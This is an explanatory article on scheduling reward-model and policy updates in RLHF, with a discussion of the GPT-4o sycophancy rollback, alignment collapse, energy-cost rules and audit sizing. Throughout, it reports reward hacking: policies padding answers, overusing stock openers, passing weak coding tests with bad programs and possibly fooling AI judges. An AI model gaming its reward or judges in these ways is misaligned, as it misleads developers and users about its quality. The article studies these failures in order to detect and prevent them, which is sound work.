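OpenAI monitored the new version over the weekend and had concluded by Sunday 27 April that its behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The rollback was also a form of responsiveness. It put the previous version back in use about five days after the release began, without new labels, reward model training or policy training. A rollback uses very little energy, but the energy used to train the failed version is lost. For an update like Olmo 3's Instruct version, the loss would be about 4,800 kWh.

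A developer that keeps the earlier version ready can therefore update slowly and still respond quickly to a bad release. However, a rollback also removes any improvements the update made, and it can't add behaviour the policy never had. For example, if the rule on medicine doses changes, restoring last month's policy would only bring back referrals to a pharmacist.

### When the policy shapes its next reward model

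Even accurate feedback can cause problems if the policy influences which answers people judge. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) analyse this feedback loop in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*. A change in the policy affects its future scores directly, by changing its answers, and indirectly, because those answers become training data for the next reward model. Ordinary policy training accounts only for the direct effect.

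Let $\theta$ be the policy's weights and $\phi^*$ the weights the reward model reaches after retraining on the policy's answers. If $J$ is the usual KL-penalised objective, the total gradient is

$$\nabla F = \underbrace{\nabla_\theta J}_{\text{ordinary policy gradient}} + \underbrace{\left(\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}\right)^{\top}\nabla_\phi J}_{\text{effect on the next reward model}}$$

The added part, called the steering term, combines how far retraining would move the reward model's weights with how much that movement would change the policy's average score. The movement can be calculated because the reward model's loss, $L$, has zero slope at its minimum. When the policy changes the training data, the weights must move to bring the slope back to zero, which gives

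$$\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta} = -\left[\nabla^2_{\phi\phi}L\right]^{-1}\nabla^2_{\phi\theta}L$$

The matrix in brackets is the curvature of the loss. A small change in the data can move the weights far in directions where the loss is nearly flat.

Training that ignores the steering term can lead to what Gauthier and colleagues call "alignment collapse". Suppose the reward model scores padded summaries too highly. The policy writes more padding, labellers mark it down, and the next reward model corrects the error. But by then the policy may have started overusing lists, which the reward model also scores too highly, and the cycle starts again. If the reward model is too simple to fit all the labels, correcting one error may also create another.

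### Foresighted policy optimisation

The proposed remedy, foresighted policy optimisation (FPO), adds an approximation of the steering term to the reward. In its simplest form, the corrected reward is

$$r - \gamma\,(r-U)\,\|\nabla_\phi r\|^2$$

where $U$ is the answer's true value, $\gamma$ sets the strength of the correction, and $\|\nabla_\phi r\|^2$ measures how easily training can change the answer's score. Suppose a padded summary scores 4 but deserves 1, and a concise one scores 3 and deserves 3. If $\gamma$ times the last factor is 0.5 for both, the padded summary's reward falls to 2.5 while the concise one keeps its 3.

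Developers don't know $U$, so Gauthier and colleagues also propose a "lookahead" version that compares two successive reward models. If retraining lowered a summary's score from 4 to 3, this version treats the summary as still overrated and reduces its reward further.

Including the full steering term could also be risky because it rewards the policy for any answer whose label would raise the policy's future scores, whether or not those scores are deserved. The simplified correction is probably safer because it accounts only for how training on an answer would change that answer's own score.

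### Results in toy problems and on Llama

In one toy problem, the policy chose a point in ten dimensions, and the true value was highest at one target point. The reward model was a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units. It received five new samples in each of 4,000 rounds and kept only the latest 50. The ordinary policy moved towards the target and then drifted away, while the FPO policy reached it. FPO used the true values here, which a real developer would not have.

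Collapse was more likely when the reward model was too small. Widening both hidden layers to 256 units largely prevented it, even without FPO. Keeping all past samples also let the ordinary policy come close to the target, but keeping 500 instead of 50 did not reliably help.

The language model experiment used Llama-3.2-1B. For each of 500 prompts, the policy wrote eight short answers and trained on the one with the highest score. A frozen copy of the starting model stood in for human judges. The trained policies then answered 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and another model, Qwen3.5-9B, compared their answers.

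| Method, compared with ordinary training | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPO using the simulated judge's preferences | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.22% |
| Lookahead FPO | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.63% |

Only lookahead FPO would be practical with human judges, and its advantage is uncertain. The paper reports a p-value of 0.029 from a one-sided test, but a two-sided test would give about 0.057. All results come from a single random seed.

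The larger gain may have other explanations. The simulated judge preferred text to which the starting model assigned high probability, so the correction may have worked partly like a KL penalty. In several of the published examples, the model trained with this version of FPO also declined to answer, even when the ordinarily trained model answered correctly. This may have helped its scores, because the judge's instructions penalised false statements. The comparison also left out the starting model, so it doesn't show that ordinary training made Llama worse.

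The theory also assumes that the reward model's loss is strongly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point, and that retraining gets close to that point before the policy changes again. In the toy problem with the neural network, the loss failed the convexity condition at all 81 checkpoints tested, but the approximate correction still pointed in nearly the same direction as the one that used the full curvature. For Llama, the researchers trained only the reward model's final layer, which makes the loss convex. But the layer took just one small training step for every four prompts, so it was probably far from the minimum.

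### Evidence that retraining usually helps

Most experiments with language models favour retraining on current answers. Retraining reduced overoptimisation in the four rounds on AlpacaFarm, and Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers preferred a policy whose reward model had learned partly from newer answers. *Cooper* (2025) describes a method that updates the reward model alongside the policy during mathematics training. With a fixed reward model, accuracy on test problems fell from 58% to below 52% around step 120, while the training reward jumped to nearly its maximum. With continual updates, accuracy reached 58.05% and the reward stayed around 0.5.

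However, a single update may not be enough. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter policy to reply to patients as a counsellor. Its score on an outside test peaked at 3.69 and fell to 3.37 by step 200, although its score from the reward model kept rising. By the end, about 60% of its replies began with "Okay".

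The researchers listed the habits that the reward model seemed to encourage and made about 15,000 new pairs to discourage them, without new human labels. They added these to the original 30,000 pairs and retrained the reward model. Policy quality again rose and then fell, and most of the new bad habits differed from the old ones. Every preferred reply in the new pairs had a high score from the old reward model, so the pairs could have passed on any bias not on the list.

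Baldo and colleagues got better results by frequently correcting the reward during policy training, without changing the reward model itself. Every five steps, a language model read 32 rollouts and could add one written penalty, which a judge then applied to every new rollout. The final score was 3.80.

### What decides between improvement and collapse

Retraining is likely to help when the new labels are accurate, the reward model is large enough to learn from them, and the developer keeps old labels that are still valid. These conditions do not fully explain the results, because on AlpacaFarm the reward models were far smaller than the gold model, and even those trained only on the latest labels improved on the first round.

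Another difference is where the policy starts each round. Gauthier and colleagues always continued from the latest policy, an approach that also led to overoptimisation on AlpacaFarm. Restarting from the supervised model may therefore be an important safeguard, but no experiment has compared all these factors in one language model.

How long the policy trains after the update also matters. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) found that training a policy on the corrected reward function for longer than during the correction improved results in a pandemic simulation, but training for much longer worsened them in a blood glucose simulation. The paper recommends training the policy for the same number of steps as during the correction.

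Some of these safeguards use little energy compared with policy training. Doubling the size of the reward model would add at most about 9% to the energy for an Instruct update, but restarting the policy could add much more.

A slower schedule would not reliably prevent collapse. If the developer retrains the reward model less often while the policy keeps training, the policy has longer to exploit each version. Slowing policy training as well would mean fewer passes through the feedback loop, but each could go wrong in the same way. None of these studies varied the time between updates. Using the extra time to collect more labels might help, especially labels for the kinds of answers the policy has only recently started to produce.

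### Less time to test each version

Frequent updates can also leave too little time for testing. Suppose a new version raises the share of sycophantic answers from 2% to 3%. Testers would need to read about 3,800 answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the 5% significance level. At two minutes per answer, that would take about 250 hours. Repeating the test for every update would take about 1,000 hours a year with updates every 12 weeks, but 13,000 hours with weekly updates.

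Extra staff can't speed up every test. If a problem appears only after users have talked to a model for four weeks, a developer with weekly releases will have released several more versions before anyone sees the effect, and it may be hard to tell which update caused it. OpenAI said it had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time, and a short trial would be unlikely to reveal those changes.

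OpenAI had no test for sycophancy when it released the April update and gave too little weight to its testers' doubts, so a longer trial of the same kind might not have changed the decision. It did not say that it had lacked time for testing. After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems as grounds for stopping a release and said it would sometimes add an early trial for volunteers. These steps could slow each update.

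Small, frequent updates make problems easier to trace when each update changes only one thing. Five changes that each look harmless can combine in 26 ways, and a team is unlikely to test them all. A slower schedule gives testers more time, but much of that benefit is lost if the developer puts more changes into each release.

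## Deciding when to update

A developer can update a reward model on fixed dates, when a measurement crosses a limit (a trigger), or when they expect waiting to cost more than updating. Fixed dates are easy to plan, but they don't adjust to how fast the reward model is losing accuracy. Triggers adjust to this, but they can fire by mistake or too late. To compare costs, the developer has to put a price on poor answers, which is hard.

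### Balancing the cost of updating against the cost of waiting

Suppose a full update costs $c$, and the loss from staleness starts at zero and grows by $a$ per day. After $t$ days the developer is losing $at$ per day, so an interval of $T$ days has a total loss of $aT^2/2$. Adding the cost of one update and dividing by $T$ gives the average daily cost:

$$C(T) = \frac{c}{T} + \frac{aT}{2}$$

Longer intervals reduce the first term and increase the second. The sum is smallest where its slope is zero:

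$$-\frac{c}{T^2} + \frac{a}{2} = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad T^{*} = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{a}}$$

If updates become four times as expensive, the best interval only doubles.

To apply the rule to energy, the developer has to express the loss in kWh too. Suppose $a$ is 10 kWh-equivalents per day squared, so that on the tenth day staleness does as much harm as wasting 100 kWh. The rule then gives an update every 31 days for a model like Olmo 3's Instruct version, which uses 4,784 kWh per update, and every 140 days for a model like Think, which uses 98,464 kWh.

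The value of 10 for $a$ is invented, which is the rule's weak point. The interval for Instruct would be 98 days if $a$ were 1 and 10 days if $a$ were 100. Even a fourfold error in $a$ does limited harm, because it makes the interval twice or half the ideal length, which raises the average cost by only 25%. A hundredfold error makes the average cost about five times the minimum, and nobody has measured $a$ well enough to rule out an error that large.

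A more basic objection is that harm from misalignment can't be measured in energy at all. The developer saves the electricity while users suffer the harm, and no energy saving makes up for advice that leads someone to take a dangerous dose. The rule also tolerates more harm from a model simply because it takes more energy to train. Just before an update, the assumed loss is 309 kWh-equivalents a day for Instruct and 1,403 for Think, although Think's users have no reason to accept worse answers.

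### Setting a minimum quality instead

The alternative is to fix a minimum quality and use the least energy that keeps to it. If quality starts at a margin $m$ above the minimum and falls steadily at rate $q$, it reaches the minimum after

$$T_{\max} = \frac{m}{q}$$

This is the latest time to release a new version, however much energy and compute the update takes. Releasing earlier would mean more updates a year, which would use more energy.

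For example, suppose the reward model agrees with people on 75% of pairs at release, the minimum is 70%, and agreement falls by 0.05 percentage points a day. The next version is then due after 100 days. The cost rule gives different answers:

| Model | Rule | Interval | Agreement just before the update | Energy per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | Cost | 31 days | 73.5% | 56,500 kWh |
| Instruct | Minimum quality | 100 days | 70% | 17,500 kWh |
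| Think | Cost | 140 days | 68% | 256,000 kWh |
| Think | Minimum quality | 100 days | 70% | 359,000 kWh |

For Instruct, the cost rule uses about three times as much energy to keep quality well above the minimum. For Think, it saves energy by letting quality fall below the minimum for the last 40 days. A developer who trusts their estimate of $a$ could calculate both intervals and use the shorter one.

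Setting the minimum still requires judgement, but developers and users can discuss how good the answers must be without expressing harm in units of electricity. The developer can also estimate $q$ from repeated tests. Agreement is only a proxy for the quality of the policy's answers, so a developer might also set minimums for the win rate or for particular safety tests.

If labelling, training and testing take eight weeks, an update due for release on day 100 must start by day 44, when agreement is still 72.8%. The developer should measure the margin at release, because the new labels will be several weeks old by then.

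### Cost-based rules for other kinds of model

Researchers have tested more elaborate rules on classifiers, which sort inputs into categories such as late and punctual flights. Mahadevan and Mathioudakis (2023), in *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models*, introduced the Cost-Aware Retraining Algorithm (CARA). For each query $z$ from a user, CARA estimates the cost of keeping the old model from its errors on a batch $D$ of new labelled examples:

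$$\psi(z) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D} \mathrm{sim}(z,x)\,\ell(x,y)$$

Here $\ell$ is 1 if the model mislabels example $x$ and 0 otherwise, and $\mathrm{sim}$ measures how closely the example resembles the query. For example, if a model misjudges the prices of studio flats but customers only ask about mansions, the staleness cost is low. CARA then subtracts the same sum computed over the model's original training data, so that a task that was always difficult doesn't prompt retraining.

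The system's administrator decides how many wrong answers a given amount of retraining is equivalent to. In the paper's example, five seconds of training count as much as 150 wrong answers. One version of CARA retrains when the staleness cost of the current batch passes a threshold, another when the total staleness cost since the last retraining passes a threshold, and a third at regular intervals. Each version uses the threshold or interval that would have given the lowest cost over 25 past batches.

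The table shows how much each method's total cost exceeded that of the best schedule in hindsight, averaged over a range of retraining costs. ADWIN is a drift detector that compares a model's recent errors with its older ones.

| Data | CARA, threshold | CARA, regular intervals | Never retraining | ADWIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity prices | 8% | 64% | 17% | 286% |
| Flight delays | 6% | 5% | 141% | 86% |
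| Forest types | 26% | 38% | 189% | 74% |

CARA's reported average accuracy on real data was equal to or lower than that of drift detectors, although the paper's abstract describes it as more accurate. On the forest-type dataset, the threshold version was right 66% of the time and ADWIN 80%. CARA's advantage came from retraining less often and accepting more errors, as the cost rule does for Think. A simpler rule, which retrained whenever one batch's staleness cost exceeded the retraining cost, needed no tuning and came within three percentage points of the threshold version on all three datasets.

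Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, base the decision on forecasts. Their method uses the results of a few past models to predict the error rates of the current model and of models that don't exist yet. It then estimates the range of possible total costs, and retrains if

$$Q_{95}(\text{cost if retraining now}) < Q_{95}(\text{cost if keeping the model})$$

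where $Q_{95}$ is the level that the cost has a 95% chance of staying below. Comparing these high levels instead of the averages guards against choices that could turn out very badly.

The developer must supply $\alpha$, the cost of retraining divided by the cost of getting every prediction in one period wrong. Regol and colleagues also limit how many retrainings over $T$ periods could be worthwhile:

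$$T - \sqrt{\alpha/L}$$

Here $L$ is the most that one more period of data can change the error rate. With 12 monthly decisions, an $L$ of one percentage point and an $\alpha$ of 1.44, the limit is zero, so the developer does not need to consider retraining. The limit is loose. In one test it ruled out retraining only when $\alpha$ was above 0.96, although the best schedule already included no retraining from an $\alpha$ of around 0.5.

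The researchers compared their method with three drift detectors and the three versions of CARA on two synthetic datasets and five real ones, which covered electricity prices, flight delays, Yelp reviews, game reviews and wildlife photographs. Their method had the lowest combined cost on every dataset except flight delays, where CARA was slightly better. Its advantage over the next best method was 18% on the photographs and 5% on electricity prices, but less than 0.1% on Yelp reviews.

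On electricity prices, the method retrained 2.5 times on average when the retraining cost was low and 0.1 times when it was high, compared with 5.6 and 0 for the best schedule. ADWIN retrained once in both cases because it doesn't account for cost. In a separate test on game reviews, only a large error in $\alpha$ raised the total cost by more than 1%. This is reassuring for a developer with a rough estimate of $\alpha$, but not for one who doubts that harm can be expressed as a cost.

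A developer can also fix the resource budget and minimize errors within it. *RCCDA* (Piaseczny, Shisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes a rule that keeps a running total of resource use above the budget. The larger this excess, the greater the expected benefit needed to justify an update. With a budget of 2,400 kWh a month, one Instruct update would leave an excess of 2,384 kWh, which would take another month to clear. The rule suits a developer with a fixed energy allowance, but it could delay an urgent update if the last one was recent.

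### Assumptions that fail for reward models

None of these rules was designed for reward models. They assume that the retrained model answers users directly, so its accuracy determines the quality of the service. In RLHF, users benefit from a new reward model only after the policy has trained against it.

The rules also assume that retraining doesn't affect future data. That is reasonable for a classifier that predicts flight delays, but updating a reward model can shift the policy that generates its future data, and a forecast based on the age of past models would miss that shift.

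Feedback is also scarcer for assistants. An airline learns whether each flight was late, but an assistant's developer has to pay people to compare answers, and they often disagree. The cost formulas also add up errors as if all were equally harmful, although one dangerous answer about medicine can do more harm than a thousand dull summaries.

Finally, these methods need data from earlier periods, with a trained model for each. In the main experiments by Regol and colleagues, they learned from seven such periods. A developer who updates quarterly would need nearly two years to collect that many, and would probably change the training method in that time.

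### Fixed dates against triggers

Retraining on a fixed schedule can work better than retraining when a drift detector is triggered. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) reports 3,933 simulations in which a small classifier could retrain only 5, 10 or 20 times. The table shows the classifier's average accuracy on synthetic data after drift began, for simulations in which it stayed fixed between retrainings, as a released policy normally does.

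| Type of drift | Fixed dates | Error threshold | ADWIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden | 70.3% | 61.8% | 61.4% |
| Gradual | 71.2% | 61.4% | 55.2% |
| Recurring | 56.0% | 60.1% | 57.8% |

The triggers' advantage under recurring drift could be due to chance. The error threshold did poorly because noise often triggered it. When retraining was quick, it used up its budget before the drift, firing 11.7 times on average, and never fired afterwards. ADWIN, by contrast, used only 30% of its budget under gradual drift, because errors rose too slowly for it to detect.

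Delays also reduced the number of updates, because the simulation did not start a new retraining while another was in progress. When retraining took 520 steps and the schedule called for one every 500, the simulation skipped every other retraining. An eight-week update on a six-week schedule would have the same problem. But longer delays raised the error threshold's accuracy under sudden drift from 49.3% to 71.7%, because they stopped it from wasting its budget so early. A developer could get the same benefit by setting a minimum gap between triggered updates.

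These results seem to conflict with CARA's, where regular intervals did much worse than a threshold on electricity prices. But CARA chose its threshold by weighing past costs, while Dasari's triggers depended only on errors. The simulations also used a linear classifier that learned the correct labels immediately. The results are a good reason to distrust an untested trigger, but weak evidence that fixed dates are better for RLHF. Dasari suggests combining regular updates with extra triggered ones, but the study did not test this.

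### What a trigger can measure

**KL distance** is the signal that needs the least extra compute, because the trainer usually calculates it anyway. If earlier tests showed true quality peaking at 55 nats, a developer could trigger an update at half the distance to that peak. This is about 14 nats, because KL divergence grows with the square of the distance.

Passing this limit is a reason to check the answers, but it doesn't prove that they are worse. Wang, Zhang and colleagues edited a reward model in several ways and continued training a 1.7-billion-parameter policy against each version (*Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, 2026). By step 200, the gap between the original reward model's scores and those of stronger reward models had generally grown most where the policy had moved furthest. In a later test, the policy again moved further after some edits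 than others, but quality did not fall with distance.

**Disagreement within an ensemble** can show that the policy is writing unfamiliar answers. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) points out that an ordinary single score carries no principled measure of uncertainty, so this signal needs several reward models or one that predicts a range of scores. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) estimates uncertainty during policy training by comparing each answer's predicted range with those of recent answers. An update trigger built this way might miss gradual change, because padded answers look normal once most recent answers are padded. Comparing new answers with those from just after the last update would avoid this, but errors that every model shares would still go unnoticed.

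A stronger AI judge can reveal some of those errors. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) scores the policy's answers every 20 training steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from a different model family. A constant bias in either judge shifts all its scores by the same amount, so it can't make one judge's scores rise while the other's fall. A growing gap between the two is therefore a better trigger for an update than a gap of a particular size. Both judges' scores may still rise if the policy learns to fool both.

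*EvalStop* (2026) stops policy training when scores on an outside evaluation decline. It wrongly stopped 1.5% of healthy runs, but these runs were simulated with artificial training curves, so the rate for real runs could be quite different.

**Fresh human audits** are the only signal here that can reliably detect preference drift, since even a stronger AI judge may have the same outdated preferences as the reward model. In an audit, people rank the current policy's answers to recent prompts, and the developer measures how often the reward model's rankings match theirs.

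### How many pairs an audit needs

Suppose agreement was 75% after the last update and the developer wants to detect a fall to 70%. The test should raise a false alarm no more than 5% of the time and detect a real fall 80% of the time. The number of pairs needed is

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.75\times0.25}+0.842\sqrt{0.70\times0.30}}{0.75-0.70}\right)^2 \approx 480$$

The figures 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal distribution's values for the 5% and 80% limits. The alarm goes off if the reward model agrees with people on 344 pairs or fewer (about 71.7%). At $1.30 and two minutes a pair, the audit costs about $630 and takes 16 hours.

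The calculation treats the starting figure of 75% as exact. If the developer estimated it from a sample of the same size, each sample needs about 985 pairs. The developer should measure the starting figure on the newly released policy's answers, because Bai and colleagues found that reward models agree with people less often on newer policies' answers even when training is going well.

Detecting smaller drops in agreement requires much larger audits. Detecting a drop from 75% to 73% takes about 2,950 pairs. To give eight weeks' notice before agreement reaches 70% in the earlier example, an audit must detect a drop to 72.8%, which takes about 2,440 pairs and costs $3,200. An audit of 480 pairs can confirm that agreement has fallen to the 70% minimum, but a slow update started then would finish too late.

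The pairs must be a random sample, or the percentage will be misleading. Targeted checks are better for finding and correcting faults during training. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) studied coding tasks in which a weak test sometimes passed bad programs and a stronger test took too many resources to run on every answer. The method grouped the answers and first checked the groups in which few had passed the weak test. This suppressed cheating with half as many strong checks, although the evidence comes from one coding task and three training runs. A developer could use random pairs to decide when to update and use any remaining checks on suspicious answers.

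### False alarms and missed changes

Even if a reward model is perfectly stable, monthly audits with a 5% false-alarm rate have a 46% chance of producing at least one false alarm in a year, and produce 0.6 a year on average. Weekly audits raise the average to 2.6. If every alarm starts a full update, weekly audits would waste about 12,400 kWh a year for a model like Instruct and 256,000 kWh for one like Think.

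A second audit can prevent most of this waste. If the developer updates only when two independent audits both raise the alarm, the false-alarm rate drops from 5% to 0.25%, or 0.03 false alarms a year with monthly checks. The chance of detecting a real fall to 70% also drops, from 80% to 64% each month. Detecting the fall would then take an average of 1.6 monthly checks instead of 1.25, a delay of about 10 days.

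Accepting a 10-day delay to avoid an unnecessary update is reasonable if the problem is a slight change in taste, but not if the policy is giving dangerous advice, because a missed fault would then do much more harm than a false alarm.

### Checking a new reward model before training the policy

After retraining the reward model, a developer can still decide against retraining the policy, which uses most of the energy. Wang and colleagues forecast how the policy would respond. They sample several answers to each prompt from the current policy and score them with both the old and the new reward model. The forecast change in a feature $f$, such as length, is

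$$\Delta f \approx \kappa\,\mathrm{Cov}(f,\; r_{\text{new}}-r_{\text{old}})$$

where the covariance compares answers to the same prompt and $\kappa$ depends on the amount of training. Suppose the policy writes a 100-word answer and a 200-word answer. The new reward model raises the short answer's score by 0.2 and lowers the long one's by 0.2. The covariance is −10, so the policy should learn to write shorter answers.

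In the main experiment, the researchers fixed their forecasts before training. The forecasts were correct about the direction of all 20 changes whose forecast was consistent across six starting policies, and they explained 82% of the variation in the responses. For three realistic replacements of the reward model, they explained 66%.

Forecasts of quality stayed accurate for less time. They ranked the edited reward models almost correctly over steps 20–30, but by step 200 the order had largely reversed. Short trial runs would have been misleading for the same reason. The realistic replacements, however, kept their order. A developer could therefore use the forecast to skip policy training when a new reward model would hardly change the behaviour of interest, but the forecast is not reliable evidence that a long run will improve quality.

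### A schedule for one assistant

In this example, an assistant like Olmo 3's Instruct version answers 10,000 messages a day. As before, agreement starts at 75% and falls by 0.05 percentage points a day, the minimum is 70%, and an update takes eight weeks. The developer would have to replace the assumed rate of decline with a measured one.

| When | Check | Action | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
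| Every month | People compare 480 random pairs of current answers | Repeat the audit if agreement is 71.7% or lower | $630 per audit |
| During policy training | KL distance, then a second judge and a sample of answers | Refresh the reward model if the old labels are still valid | 545 kWh per refresh |
| Day 44 after release, or earlier if preferences have clearly changed | Recent audits and known rule changes | Start a full update | 4,784 kWh, plus labels |
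| Any day | One confirmed case of a serious safety flaw | Restrict or roll back the policy immediately | Very little energy |

The developer needs the date on day 44 because the monthly audits are too small to give eight weeks' notice of a slow decline. The audits are meant to catch faster declines. Each audit is accurate only to within about four percentage points, so the developer should combine results from several update cycles before changing the date.

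If two audits find a problem, labellers relabel 500 old pairs. If many more labels change than the labellers' ordinary inconsistency would explain, preferences have probably drifted and the developer starts a full update early. If the old labels hold but users are sending new kinds of prompts, the developer still needs new human labels. If neither preferences nor prompts have changed, the reward model is probably misjudging the policy's own answers, and a refresh at the start of the next training run may be enough.

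The schedule, with a release every 100 days and two refreshes in each training run, uses about 21,400 kWh a year, compared with 57,400 kWh for monthly full updates without refreshes. The audits add about $7,500 a year. If agreement fell twice as fast, the next version would be due after 50 days, but an update takes 56 days. The developer would then have to start each update before releasing the previous one, or save time by changing written criteria instead of collecting labels.

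Serious safety flaws need to be handled separately because a random audit will probably miss them. If one answer in 10,000 recommends a dangerous dose, an audit of 480 pairs has only about a 9% chance of including one, even though users receive such an answer about once a day. The developer should therefore act on a single report as soon as someone reproduces the fault.

If the previous version doesn't have the flaw, the developer can restore it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Otherwise, the developer can block the affected answers with a filter or turn off the feature. The developer then immediately starts a full update, with labels aimed at the flaw, and keeps the restriction until the new policy passes a test written for that flaw.
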